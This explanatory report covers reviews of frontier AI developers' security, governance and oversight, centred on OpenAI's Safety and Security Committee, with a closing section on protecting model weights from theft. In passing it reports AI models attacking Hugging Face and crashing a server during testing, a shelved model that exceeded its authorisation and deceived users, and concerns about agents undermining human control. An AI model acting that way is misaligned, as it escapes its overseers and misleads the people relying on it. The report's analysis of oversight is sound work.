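# What reviews of frontier AI developers recommend on security, governance, transparency and outside assessment

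## What the reviews examined and what they recommended

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their own boards, outside research groups and governments have examined how they keep those models safe and secure. These reviewers have repeatedly recommended five measures, which a committee of OpenAI's board listed in September 2024: oversight by people who do not run the company, stronger security, more public information about safety work, testing of models by outside organisations, and a single framework for safety rules.

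The review covered OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but its rivals face the same questions. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) told US senators that seven companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI) explicitly aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as smart as a human. Google does much of this work in its laboratory Google DeepMind. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and xAI, Elon Musk's company, is now called SpaceXAI.

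### What a developer has to protect and control

Training a model produces a huge set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters and monitoring.

The developer also has to protect the systems it uses to train and test its models. These hold source code and training data, and a model under test often acts there as an agent that runs programs and uses tools. An intruder could tamper with the model's training, and the model itself could get into machines it isn't supposed to access.

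Toner told the senators that some companies do only as much safety work as fits before the launch date, when they should set the date according to a clear safety standard. A model can also do damage before its public release, because internal deployment, a developer's use of a model within the company, often starts earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, the company also has to guard against misuse by the public.

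Safety, security and containment are different things, though people use the words loosely. Safety means preventing a model from causing harm, whether through misuse or through its own behaviour. For example, William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Senate that o1, a model the company had announced a few days earlier, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). Safety work includes getting the model to refuse to give that help.

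Security means protecting models, code and systems against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Saunders testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models.

Containment means keeping a model's actions within the systems its developer has authorised it to use. It failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

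A company can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, it may train a model to refuse every request for help with a weapon, but somebody who steals the weights can retrain the model to comply.

### Who does the reviewing

How much a review is worth depends heavily on who conducts it and what they can see.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which conducted the 2024 review, is a board committee, the type of reviewer closest to the company. Directors on such a committee can question executives, ask for internal test results and act on what they learn. But they mostly see what management brings them, and the company decides what to tell the public.

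A company can also invite an outside body to assess it. Toner argued for independent auditors as a middle ground between total secrecy and total transparency. The company would show confidential material to a vetted partner, who would confirm that the company is telling the truth. Without a law behind this arrangement, though, the company sets the terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company. OpenAI's list of what they may see, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)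 that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

Other reviewers work from public documents alone, so they need nobody's permission and can publish what they like. But they can compare only what companies have chosen to disclose, and they cannot find out whether staff follow it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, for example, looks at developers' published safety frameworks, which link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards.

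US Senate committees can compel answers by subpoenaing witnesses and documents. Toner and Saunders testified to one such body, the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, on 17 September 2024. A single legislator writing to a company has no such power. In 2026, Representative Casar asked OpenAI for logs of that summer's security incidents, then wrote again on 2 September to complain that the company had answered without releasing them (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

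### OpenAI's 90-day review

OpenAI formed the SSC after a difficult six months. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees and investors revolted, and Altman soon returned, as TIME recounts. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever gave up their board seats.

In May 2024 Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left the company, as did Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with him. That team had worked since July 2023 on keeping AI systems under human control if they came to surpass human intelligence, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and Saunders later testified that the team's leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Also in May 2024, OpenAI was criticised for asking departing employees to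 sign agreements that barred them from disparaging the company, under threat of losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI replied that it had never enforced those terms and would remove them.

On 28 May OpenAI (2024) announced the new committee, which would advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other members were five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science. Six of the nine members, including Altman, therefore worked for the company whose processes the committee would examine. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June, and OpenAI said it would consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

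Taylor chaired the committee, which was there to review processes and make recommendations, whereas Superalignment had done research. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, was therefore not quite right to describe Altman as leading a new team with the same charge as the one he had just dismantled, but the description is a fair picture of how the move looked from outside.

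The committee had 90 days to evaluate and develop OpenAI's processes and safeguards. It would then take its recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI promised to publish an update on those the board adopted, "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security". OpenAI did not promise to publish the committee's findings or any recommendations the board rejected.

During the review, five US senators sent Altman a letter with twelve questions (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They asked how OpenAI would stop foreign adversaries from stealing a model, whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, and whether the company planned to bring independent experts into its governance, for instance on the new committee. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, cited the committee and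 its review in his reply. He also said that employees had ways to raise concerns, and repeated an earlier promise to give 20% of the company's computing resources to safety research over several years.

OpenAI published the outcome on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman, Taylor and the employee members left the committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined OpenAI's board in August, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who had all served on the committee with Altman during the review. The committee had also examined the safety evaluations of o1 and the criteria OpenAI used to judge the model fit for launch. The update does not include a verdict on either.

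### The five recommendations

The update is roughly 800 words long and appears under the company's name, not the committee's. When Christiano joined the same committee two years later, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a reasonable test for each recommendation, and the last column of the table applies it to the 2024 wording.

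| Recommendation | What the text committed OpenAI to | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent governance | The SSC becomes an independent board oversight committee with four named members. Company leadership briefs it on safety evaluations for major releases. With the full board, it oversees launches and can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. It receives regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. | The membership, yes. The briefings and any use of the power to delay, only if OpenAI or a director discloses them. |
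| Stronger security | OpenAI is "pursuing" tighter internal divisions on who can see what, more staff for round-the-clock security teams, and further investment in protecting its research and product systems. It is "carefully evaluating" a centre for sharing threat information across the industry. | Hardly. The text has no figures, deadlines or named standard. An industry centre would be visible if it came into being. |
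| Transparency | OpenAI "will look for more ways to share and explain" its safety work. It points to the system cards (reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) for GPT-4o and o1-preview. | Anyone can see whether a document appears. The text does not fix what a document must contain or when it is due. |
| Work with outside organisations | OpenAI "will explore more opportunities" for independent testing and will lead the push for industry-wide safety standards. It is developing collaborations with third-party safety organisations. | In part. Partners can confirm that an agreement exists, but the text sets no minimum for their access or for what they may publish. |
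| One safety framework | OpenAI will establish an integrated safety and security framework, with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches". The framework rests on risk assessments and needs the SSC's approval. | Only if OpenAI publishes the framework and its criteria, which the text does not promise. |

OpenAI's firm commitments, meaning those that somebody could later show it had broken, are the change of membership, the briefings and reports, the authority to delay a release, and a framework with defined criteria and the committee's approval. The authority to delay got most of the attention. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, presented it as a real increase in power for a body that had previously only made recommendations, and The Decoder put it in the headline *New oversight committee gains power to delay OpenAI releases over safety concerns*.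 However, the committee exercises this oversight "along with the full board", where Altman kept his seat, and the wording doesn't make clear whether the committee could hold back a model that the rest of the board wanted to release.

OpenAI's commitments to "explore", to "look for more ways" and to go on "carefully evaluating" are soft, because it could have kept them without adopting any new measures. This matters most for the proposed Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry body through which AI companies would warn each other about attacks. It was the most concrete new idea in the security section, and OpenAI promised only to consider it.

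Much of the remaining text describes work that was already under way. OpenAI had published system cards for some time. It was working with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on how scientists can use AI safely in bioscience research, and it had recently signed agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies set up to study AI risks. An outsider could verify all of this, but it is hard to attribute any of it to the review.

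OpenAI uses firm wording mostly for who makes decisions inside the company and soft wording mostly for what outsiders get to see. This is unfortunate because outsiders would need that access to check whether OpenAI was keeping its firm promises.

Containment is also missing from the list. The security section covers protecting OpenAI's infrastructure and sharing threat intelligence, and the framework section covers criteria for launch. Neither may cover a model that breaks out of a test environment months before launch.

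### The criticism in 2024 and OpenAI's answer

The most common complaint was that OpenAI was reviewing itself. When the committee began work, SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that it consisted entirely of insiders and that some observers expected little or no independent oversight from it. Two days before OpenAI announced the committee, Toner and McCauley had argued more broadly in the Economist that without external oversight, "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable." Toner told the Senate in September that her time on the board had taught her how fragile internal guardrails are "when money is on the line". Saunders and other current and former employees of frontier developers signed an open letter saying they did not think special corporate governance structures were sufficient to overcome the companies' financial incentives.

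Toner had lost a boardroom fight with Altman, and Saunders had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions by itself, so neither was neutral. But their argument about incentives doesn't depend on their neutrality, and it still applies after the change of membership. Removing Altman and his staff as members addressed the simplest complaint about insiders, but the four remaining members were still directors of a company that, TIME reported that month, was trying to raise money at a valuation of up to $150 billion.

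The other complaint, made in the open letter, was that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about the adequacy of their protective measures, and that the public could not count on all of them to share it voluntarily. The September update fits that description. It lists what OpenAI would do but leaves out which systems the committee examined, whom it interviewed, what weaknesses it found and how serious they were.

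Saunders's account of GPT-4, which he gave in testimony the day after the update came out, shows why this matters. One measure in the update, "expanded internal information segmentation", means dividing internal systems and data so that each employee can reach only a part, and it sounds like a remedy for the kind of hole he described. A reader of the update cannot tell whether the committee had found the hole and this was the fix, whether it had found nothing of the kind, or whether OpenAI had closed the hole long before. Saunders said that OpenAI would claim to be improving and that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

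OpenAI's board had answered Toner and McCauley in May, also in the Economist. According to Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, the directors cited a review of the November events, which had found that concerns over the pace of AI development did not cause Altman's dismissal. They added that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming", and they agreed that AI needs effective regulation. The reply is about Altman's conduct and mostly does not address whether a company can police itself when doing so conflicts with its interests. TIME noted that OpenAI later lobbied against a California bill that would have required safety protocols of developers, while more than 30 of its current and former employees publicly backed the bill.

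The proviso about safety and security in the committee's founding announcement hints at a better defence of the update's lack of detail. A company that publishes its security weaknesses helps people who want to break in. That justifies keeping quiet about access controls, but it is a much weaker reason for not disclosing how the committee judged o1 or whether the board rejected any of the committee's advice. Even for the security findings, OpenAI could have let an outside auditor read them in confidence and say publicly whether the measures were adequate.

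## Independent governance and the power to stop a release

OpenAI called its Safety and Security Committee independent in September 2024 because no executive sat on it any more. That test is narrow, because a director who has never worked for a company may still owe her seat to its chief executive, know only what managers tell her, and have no say over whether a model is released. An overseer's independence is better judged by who appoints them, what they can find out without relying on management, what they can stop, and who hears about their decisions.

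A board committee is made up of directors, who owe legal duties to the organisation and can overrule its managers. Employees on a management advisory group usually know far more about a model than any director, but they can only make recommendations. OpenAI has both kinds of body. Staff on its Safety Advisory Group judge whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and whether the safeguards are good enough, and company leaders can accept or reject their advice. The SSC, which is the board committee, oversees those leaders.

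Anthropic has a trust that elects some of its directors, so the trustees influence decisions only indirectly, through the board. An outside regulator gets its powers from the law, so a company cannot appoint or dissolve it. OpenAI's closest equivalent to such a regulator has been the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, because a charity controls OpenAI.

### OpenAI's committee after the 2025 restructuring

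OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later built its products through a for-profit subsidiary. In 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that part of the plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

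Neither attorney general objected to this version, but both attached conditions. Delaware's are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and OpenAI signed a longer list in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). These concern the SSC:

- The committee belongs to the Foundation. The company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and California's attorney general gets a copy.
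- The committee can require mitigation measures, up to halting the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings. He receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security.
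- Within a year, at least one other Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.
- The Foundation must warn California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

Under the condition on thresholds, managers can't answer an objection from the committee by showing that the model passed the company's tests.

Still, Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had (The Independent, *Who is Zico Kolter?*). Their main effect was to give somebody outside OpenAI grounds to complain if those powers shrink. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to, and California did sue OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general called a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The condition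 on independent members is weaker than Delaware Public Media reported. It said OpenAI had to add two to the SSC, but the condition applies to the Foundation's board, counts Kolter as one of the two, and doesn't require the other director to join the committee.

#### Who appoints the committee

The committee's members come from the Foundation's board, which includes Altman, and the agreements give no outsider a say in who joins that board. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by opponents of the restructuring, pointed out that every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. So the other three committee members were overseeing a company they also helped direct. Two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Each runs a business that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile it on its website.

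Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 improved matters. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on its own board and on the SSC, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. This appears to meet the condition about a second director, with only weeks left. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. He will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government will lose some of his expertise.

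Christiano was blunt about his reasons for joining. He thinks companies may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress so much that safety work can't keep up. He also worries that training AI agents to maximize reward could lead them to undermine human control and hide what they had done. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it a lot if it rose to the occasion. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. Given these views, it seems unlikely that management picked him for being easily reassured.

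#### What the committee can find out

Kolter's right to attend meetings is useful, but most of what he sees there is material that managers have prepared for the board. OpenAI also promised in 2024 that the committee would meet regularly with representatives of the safety and security teams. Those meetings let the committee get information without relying on executives, provided the executives don't choose the representatives.

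A less noticed clause in the California memorandum, which could matter more, requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models and research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Under this clause, the SSC could have its own analysts run tests. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is hard to reconcile with the agreements, which give the nonprofit's committee the final say on safety.

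#### What the committee can stop

The committee clearly has power over releases, but its power over training and internal deployment is unclear. Under a September 2024 board resolution quoted in the California memorandum, the committee oversees safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment", and development includes training. But halting a release is the only kind of stop the memorandum mentions. Whether the committee could end a training run, or take a model away from employees who are using it, may depend on the contract containing the approval right, which OpenAI hasn't published.

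Later documents don't settle the question. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote only that the SSC "may" oversee its safety decisions at each stage from training to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers internal deployment only "in some cases". Material changes to it go to the committee "for oversight", a weaker role than the approval OpenAI promised in 2024 for its integrated framework, though the company keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own standards.

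The gap matters because the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server on 4 July 2026, and the company patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, shortly before the attack. A power to block releases does not cover a decision to resume testing. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing the investigation, but the public doesn't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.

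#### Who hears about its decisions

In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions or requests for data had delayed releases on many other occasions. He said he had met no pushback. He did not name the models in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, and the group said it had no details of when or why the committee had acted.

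So the public learned about the most important use of the committee's power because a co-founder happened to sue. The attorneys general have better access, since members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose in the first report when the SSC had delayed releases and what managers had told the SSC about incidents.

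### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they would eventually choose a majority of the board. The trust elected Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, to the board in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute.

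Anthropic's trust is a better design than OpenAI's on appointments, because no Anthropic executive votes on who becomes a trustee. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement. The trust also can't stop a release. If the trustees think one is reckless, their remedy is to replace directors, which is slow, and then hope that the new ones act.

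Management makes the decisions about particular models. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve decisions to continue training or deploying a model once it reaches certain capabilities. They share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead. The officer's authority therefore explicitly covers training, while it is unclear whether the SSC's does. But Jared Kaplan, who became the officer that year, is a co-founder, so he has roughly the same commercial interests as the chief executive whose decisions he must also approve.

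Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Under its February 2025 framework, these councils and a compliance council at Google approve a response plan when a model nears a dangerous threshold. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had sought more independence, negotiating for years over a separate legal structure before Google ended the talks.

Meta's February 2025 framework leaves risk decisions to senior managers, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. Meta funds an Oversight Board that can overrule it on individual Facebook and Instagram posts. The board shows that a company can bind itself to outside decisions, but it has no authority over AI model releases. xAI registered as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but had given up that status by 2024. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI planned to make individual employees responsible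 for particular risks, and those employees ultimately answer to Musk.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | What it can learn without management | What it can stop | Who hears of its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | The Foundation's board, which includes Altman | Little, unless the Foundation uses its right to demand staff and access | A release, even one that the thresholds permit. Its power over training and internal use is unclear | The boards. The public learned of two formal delays from a trial |
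| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Little. Managers share their decisions and evidence with it | Nothing directly. It can replace the directors it elects | The public hears about new directors |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | The officer is a manager, with a manager's access | Training and deployment, together with the chief executive | The board and the trust |
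| Google DeepMind's councils | Management | The members are managers | They can withhold approval of a response plan | Whoever the company chooses to tell |
| Meta's senior managers | Management, under Zuckerberg | They are managers | A release | Whoever the company chooses to tell |
| xAI's responsible employees | Management, under Musk | They are employees | Whatever Musk lets them stop | Whoever the company chooses to tell |

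The entries for OpenAI describe late 2026. Those for the other companies rest on the policies of 2023 to 2025 described above.

### Two decisions in September 2026

OpenAI made two big release decisions within a month of each other, and they are a good test of how much an outsider can infer from the SSC's formal powers about what happens in practice.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. It expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It gave a limited set of organisations access before ordinary ChatGPT subscribers and kept the most powerful cybersecurity features for a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the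 AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release in the company's name, and press coverage also attributes the decision to OpenAI. The public record does not appear to show whether the SSC asked for the August slowdown, demanded any of the restrictions or was only briefed.

The second decision was against release. OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it was authorised to do and for telling users accurately what it had done. It was less prone to what Jain called laziness, or giving up when a task became difficult. Jain described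 a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorisation, since a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also exceed its limits. The Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to the Reuters story in The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

Neither CBS News nor Reuters mentions the SSC. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that it shouldn't be up to a private company to make it. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Such an order would take part of the decision away from OpenAI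 and settle what the SSC's published powers leave unclear.

The committee may have been behind the shelving. Kolter's testimony suggests that it often works through questions and requests, which leave no public trace. Or managers may have decided alone and told the committee afterwards. Outsiders can't tell which happened, so they can't tell whether the committee worked as intended or did nothing.

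OpenAI also gave up less by shelving the model than the headlines implied. It will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it lost one product but kept most of its investment. In November it described GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back because it needed more time. The decision was about release to customers, and Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but applies an "extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. Most of the year's incidents had begun inside the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that OpenAI did not say whether it would go on testing the model there.

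### Whether independent overseers make safer decisions

The case for giving people outside management the power to stop a release depends on three claims: that managers are under commercial pressure to release models, that people free of that pressure judge the risks better, and that those people have enough knowledge and authority to act on their judgement.

There is plenty of evidence of commercial pressure. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative in the AI race when it launched the model. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned and described a culture of "perpetual sprints" in which the company learned about problems by trial and error. Managers seem to have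 shelved GPT-6.1 Astra themselves despite this pressure, but accidents are bad for business, and after the summer of 2026 OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to look careful.

That objection shows that commercial pressure sometimes favours caution, but not that it does so reliably. A delay costs the company revenue immediately, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, perhaps much later. Public anger also fades. A few weeks after a scandal, managers may well stop the release of a model that has plainly failed its tests, but they may still make the wrong decision on a closer case once the anger has passed.

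The claim that outsiders judge better is weaker, because people who are free of a company's pressures usually know less about its models. The SSC's members are part-time directors who have to judge systems that hundreds of full-time specialists struggle to understand. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the nonprofit's safety committee needed more independence. He hoped that a truly independent body would protect the mission better than "one that feels any pull toward profits" (San Jose Inside, *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*). But some of the best-informed critics of OpenAI's safety work, including Adler and Robinson, did that work as employees.

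One reply is that the committee now has at least two members who can argue with the technical staff on equal terms, since Kolter is a professor of machine learning and Christiano is among the best-known alignment researchers. Another is that overseers can be useful without redoing the evaluations. They can notice that evidence is missing and refuse to go on without it, and Kolter testified that requests for missing evidence had repeatedly delayed models. This takes much less time than running tests, but it only works for gaps that a part-time director can spot.

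The third claim has the most problems, and the first is how the committee gets its information. A committee that relies on management's briefings misses whatever management misses, in addition to being exposed to management's biases. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took about a week in July 2026 to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Even honest managers couldn't have warned the SSC before then. Kolter's right to see everything the company's board sees doesn't help much with this, since the board didn't know either.

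The failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 shows the limits of a board's authority. The board's legal authority was never really in doubt, but it lacked the support to make the decision stick. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of the restructured company "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

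Kolter's testimony partly answers Weissman, because the committee has asked for delays and got them. Delaying a model is also a much smaller demand than removing a chief executive. Employees who would threaten to leave over a removal might not mind a delay, particularly if their own safety colleagues agree with it. The attorneys general now support the committee too, whereas nobody supported the board in 2023. But the strength of this evidence depends on which models the committee delayed and for how long, since holding back a minor release for a week is easy. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee could block a flagship model for months while a competitor was gaining a lead and management wanted to launch.

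Of the two weaknesses, the SSC's limited access to information looks easier to fix. If a few analysts worked for the SSC and had direct access to test results and incident logs, it would depend much less on what managers notice and choose to pass on. The California memorandum already lets the Foundation demand them.

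## Protecting model weights from theft

A board committee can delay a model's release, but it can't control a stolen copy. Whoever holds the copy can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can't cut them off because they don't need an account. By contrast, when Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it could ban and report their accounts. It could do so because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

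The thief could also train the model to stop refusing requests. Users can already do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless".

Stolen weights are also cheap to use, because the thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays little more than the price of the computers to run it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

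Theft arguably matters less when good models are already free. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 beats some closed frontier models on certain tasks, although it still trails the best ones. If the gap is that small, an attacker gains only a modest lead by stealing an ordinary chatbot. The argument is much weaker for a model like GPT-6 Astra, because a thief would get its most powerful cybersecurity features, which OpenAI limited to a small group of testers.

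### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors against real targets.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software flaws, including "zero-days" that the software's maker doesn't know about |
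| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking staff into giving up a login, cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | Breaking its encryption, planting a backdoor in it |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a less protected copy of the weights or a badly configured server |
| AI-specific attacks | Attacking machine-learning software, or imitating a model by training another on its answers (distillation) |
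| Unusual access to data or networks | Reaching networks with no internet connection, reading signals that equipment leaks, wiretapping |
| Physical access | Planting a device, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | Compromising the equipment, code or vendors a company relies on |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired |

Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company may have excellent software security and still lose its weights to a bribed engineer, or to someone who finds a forgotten copy.

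The experts also estimated, on a scale from one to five, how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. RAND used these estimates to define five security levels. Each level is meant to stop one class of attacker and includes defences against every method that class can feasibly use. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

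| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, mandatory outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
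| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Narrow interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network for storage, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

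SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND also describes SL5, the highest level, more cautiously than SL4. It says an SL4 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, but only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system would thwart most of its attackers.

The levels are less precise than they look. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND also said its lists were not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a company that claims to meet SL3 is partly relying on its own interpretation.

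### How the main measures work

In 2024, OpenAI's committee recommended dividing internal networks and information, which limits what an intruder gains from a single success. Suppose someone tricks a recruiter into giving up a password. If the network is undivided, the intruder can explore from the recruiter's laptop until they find a server that holds weights. Dividing the network restricts that password to the recruiting systems, so the intruder has to break through another barrier to go further.

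Two-person approval guards against intruders or dishonest employees who already have access to an authorised account. The software won't copy the weights until a second authorised person confirms the request with separate credentials, so bribing one engineer isn't enough. This fails if the two people collude, or if the second approves every request without reading it, which is likely when requests are frequent.

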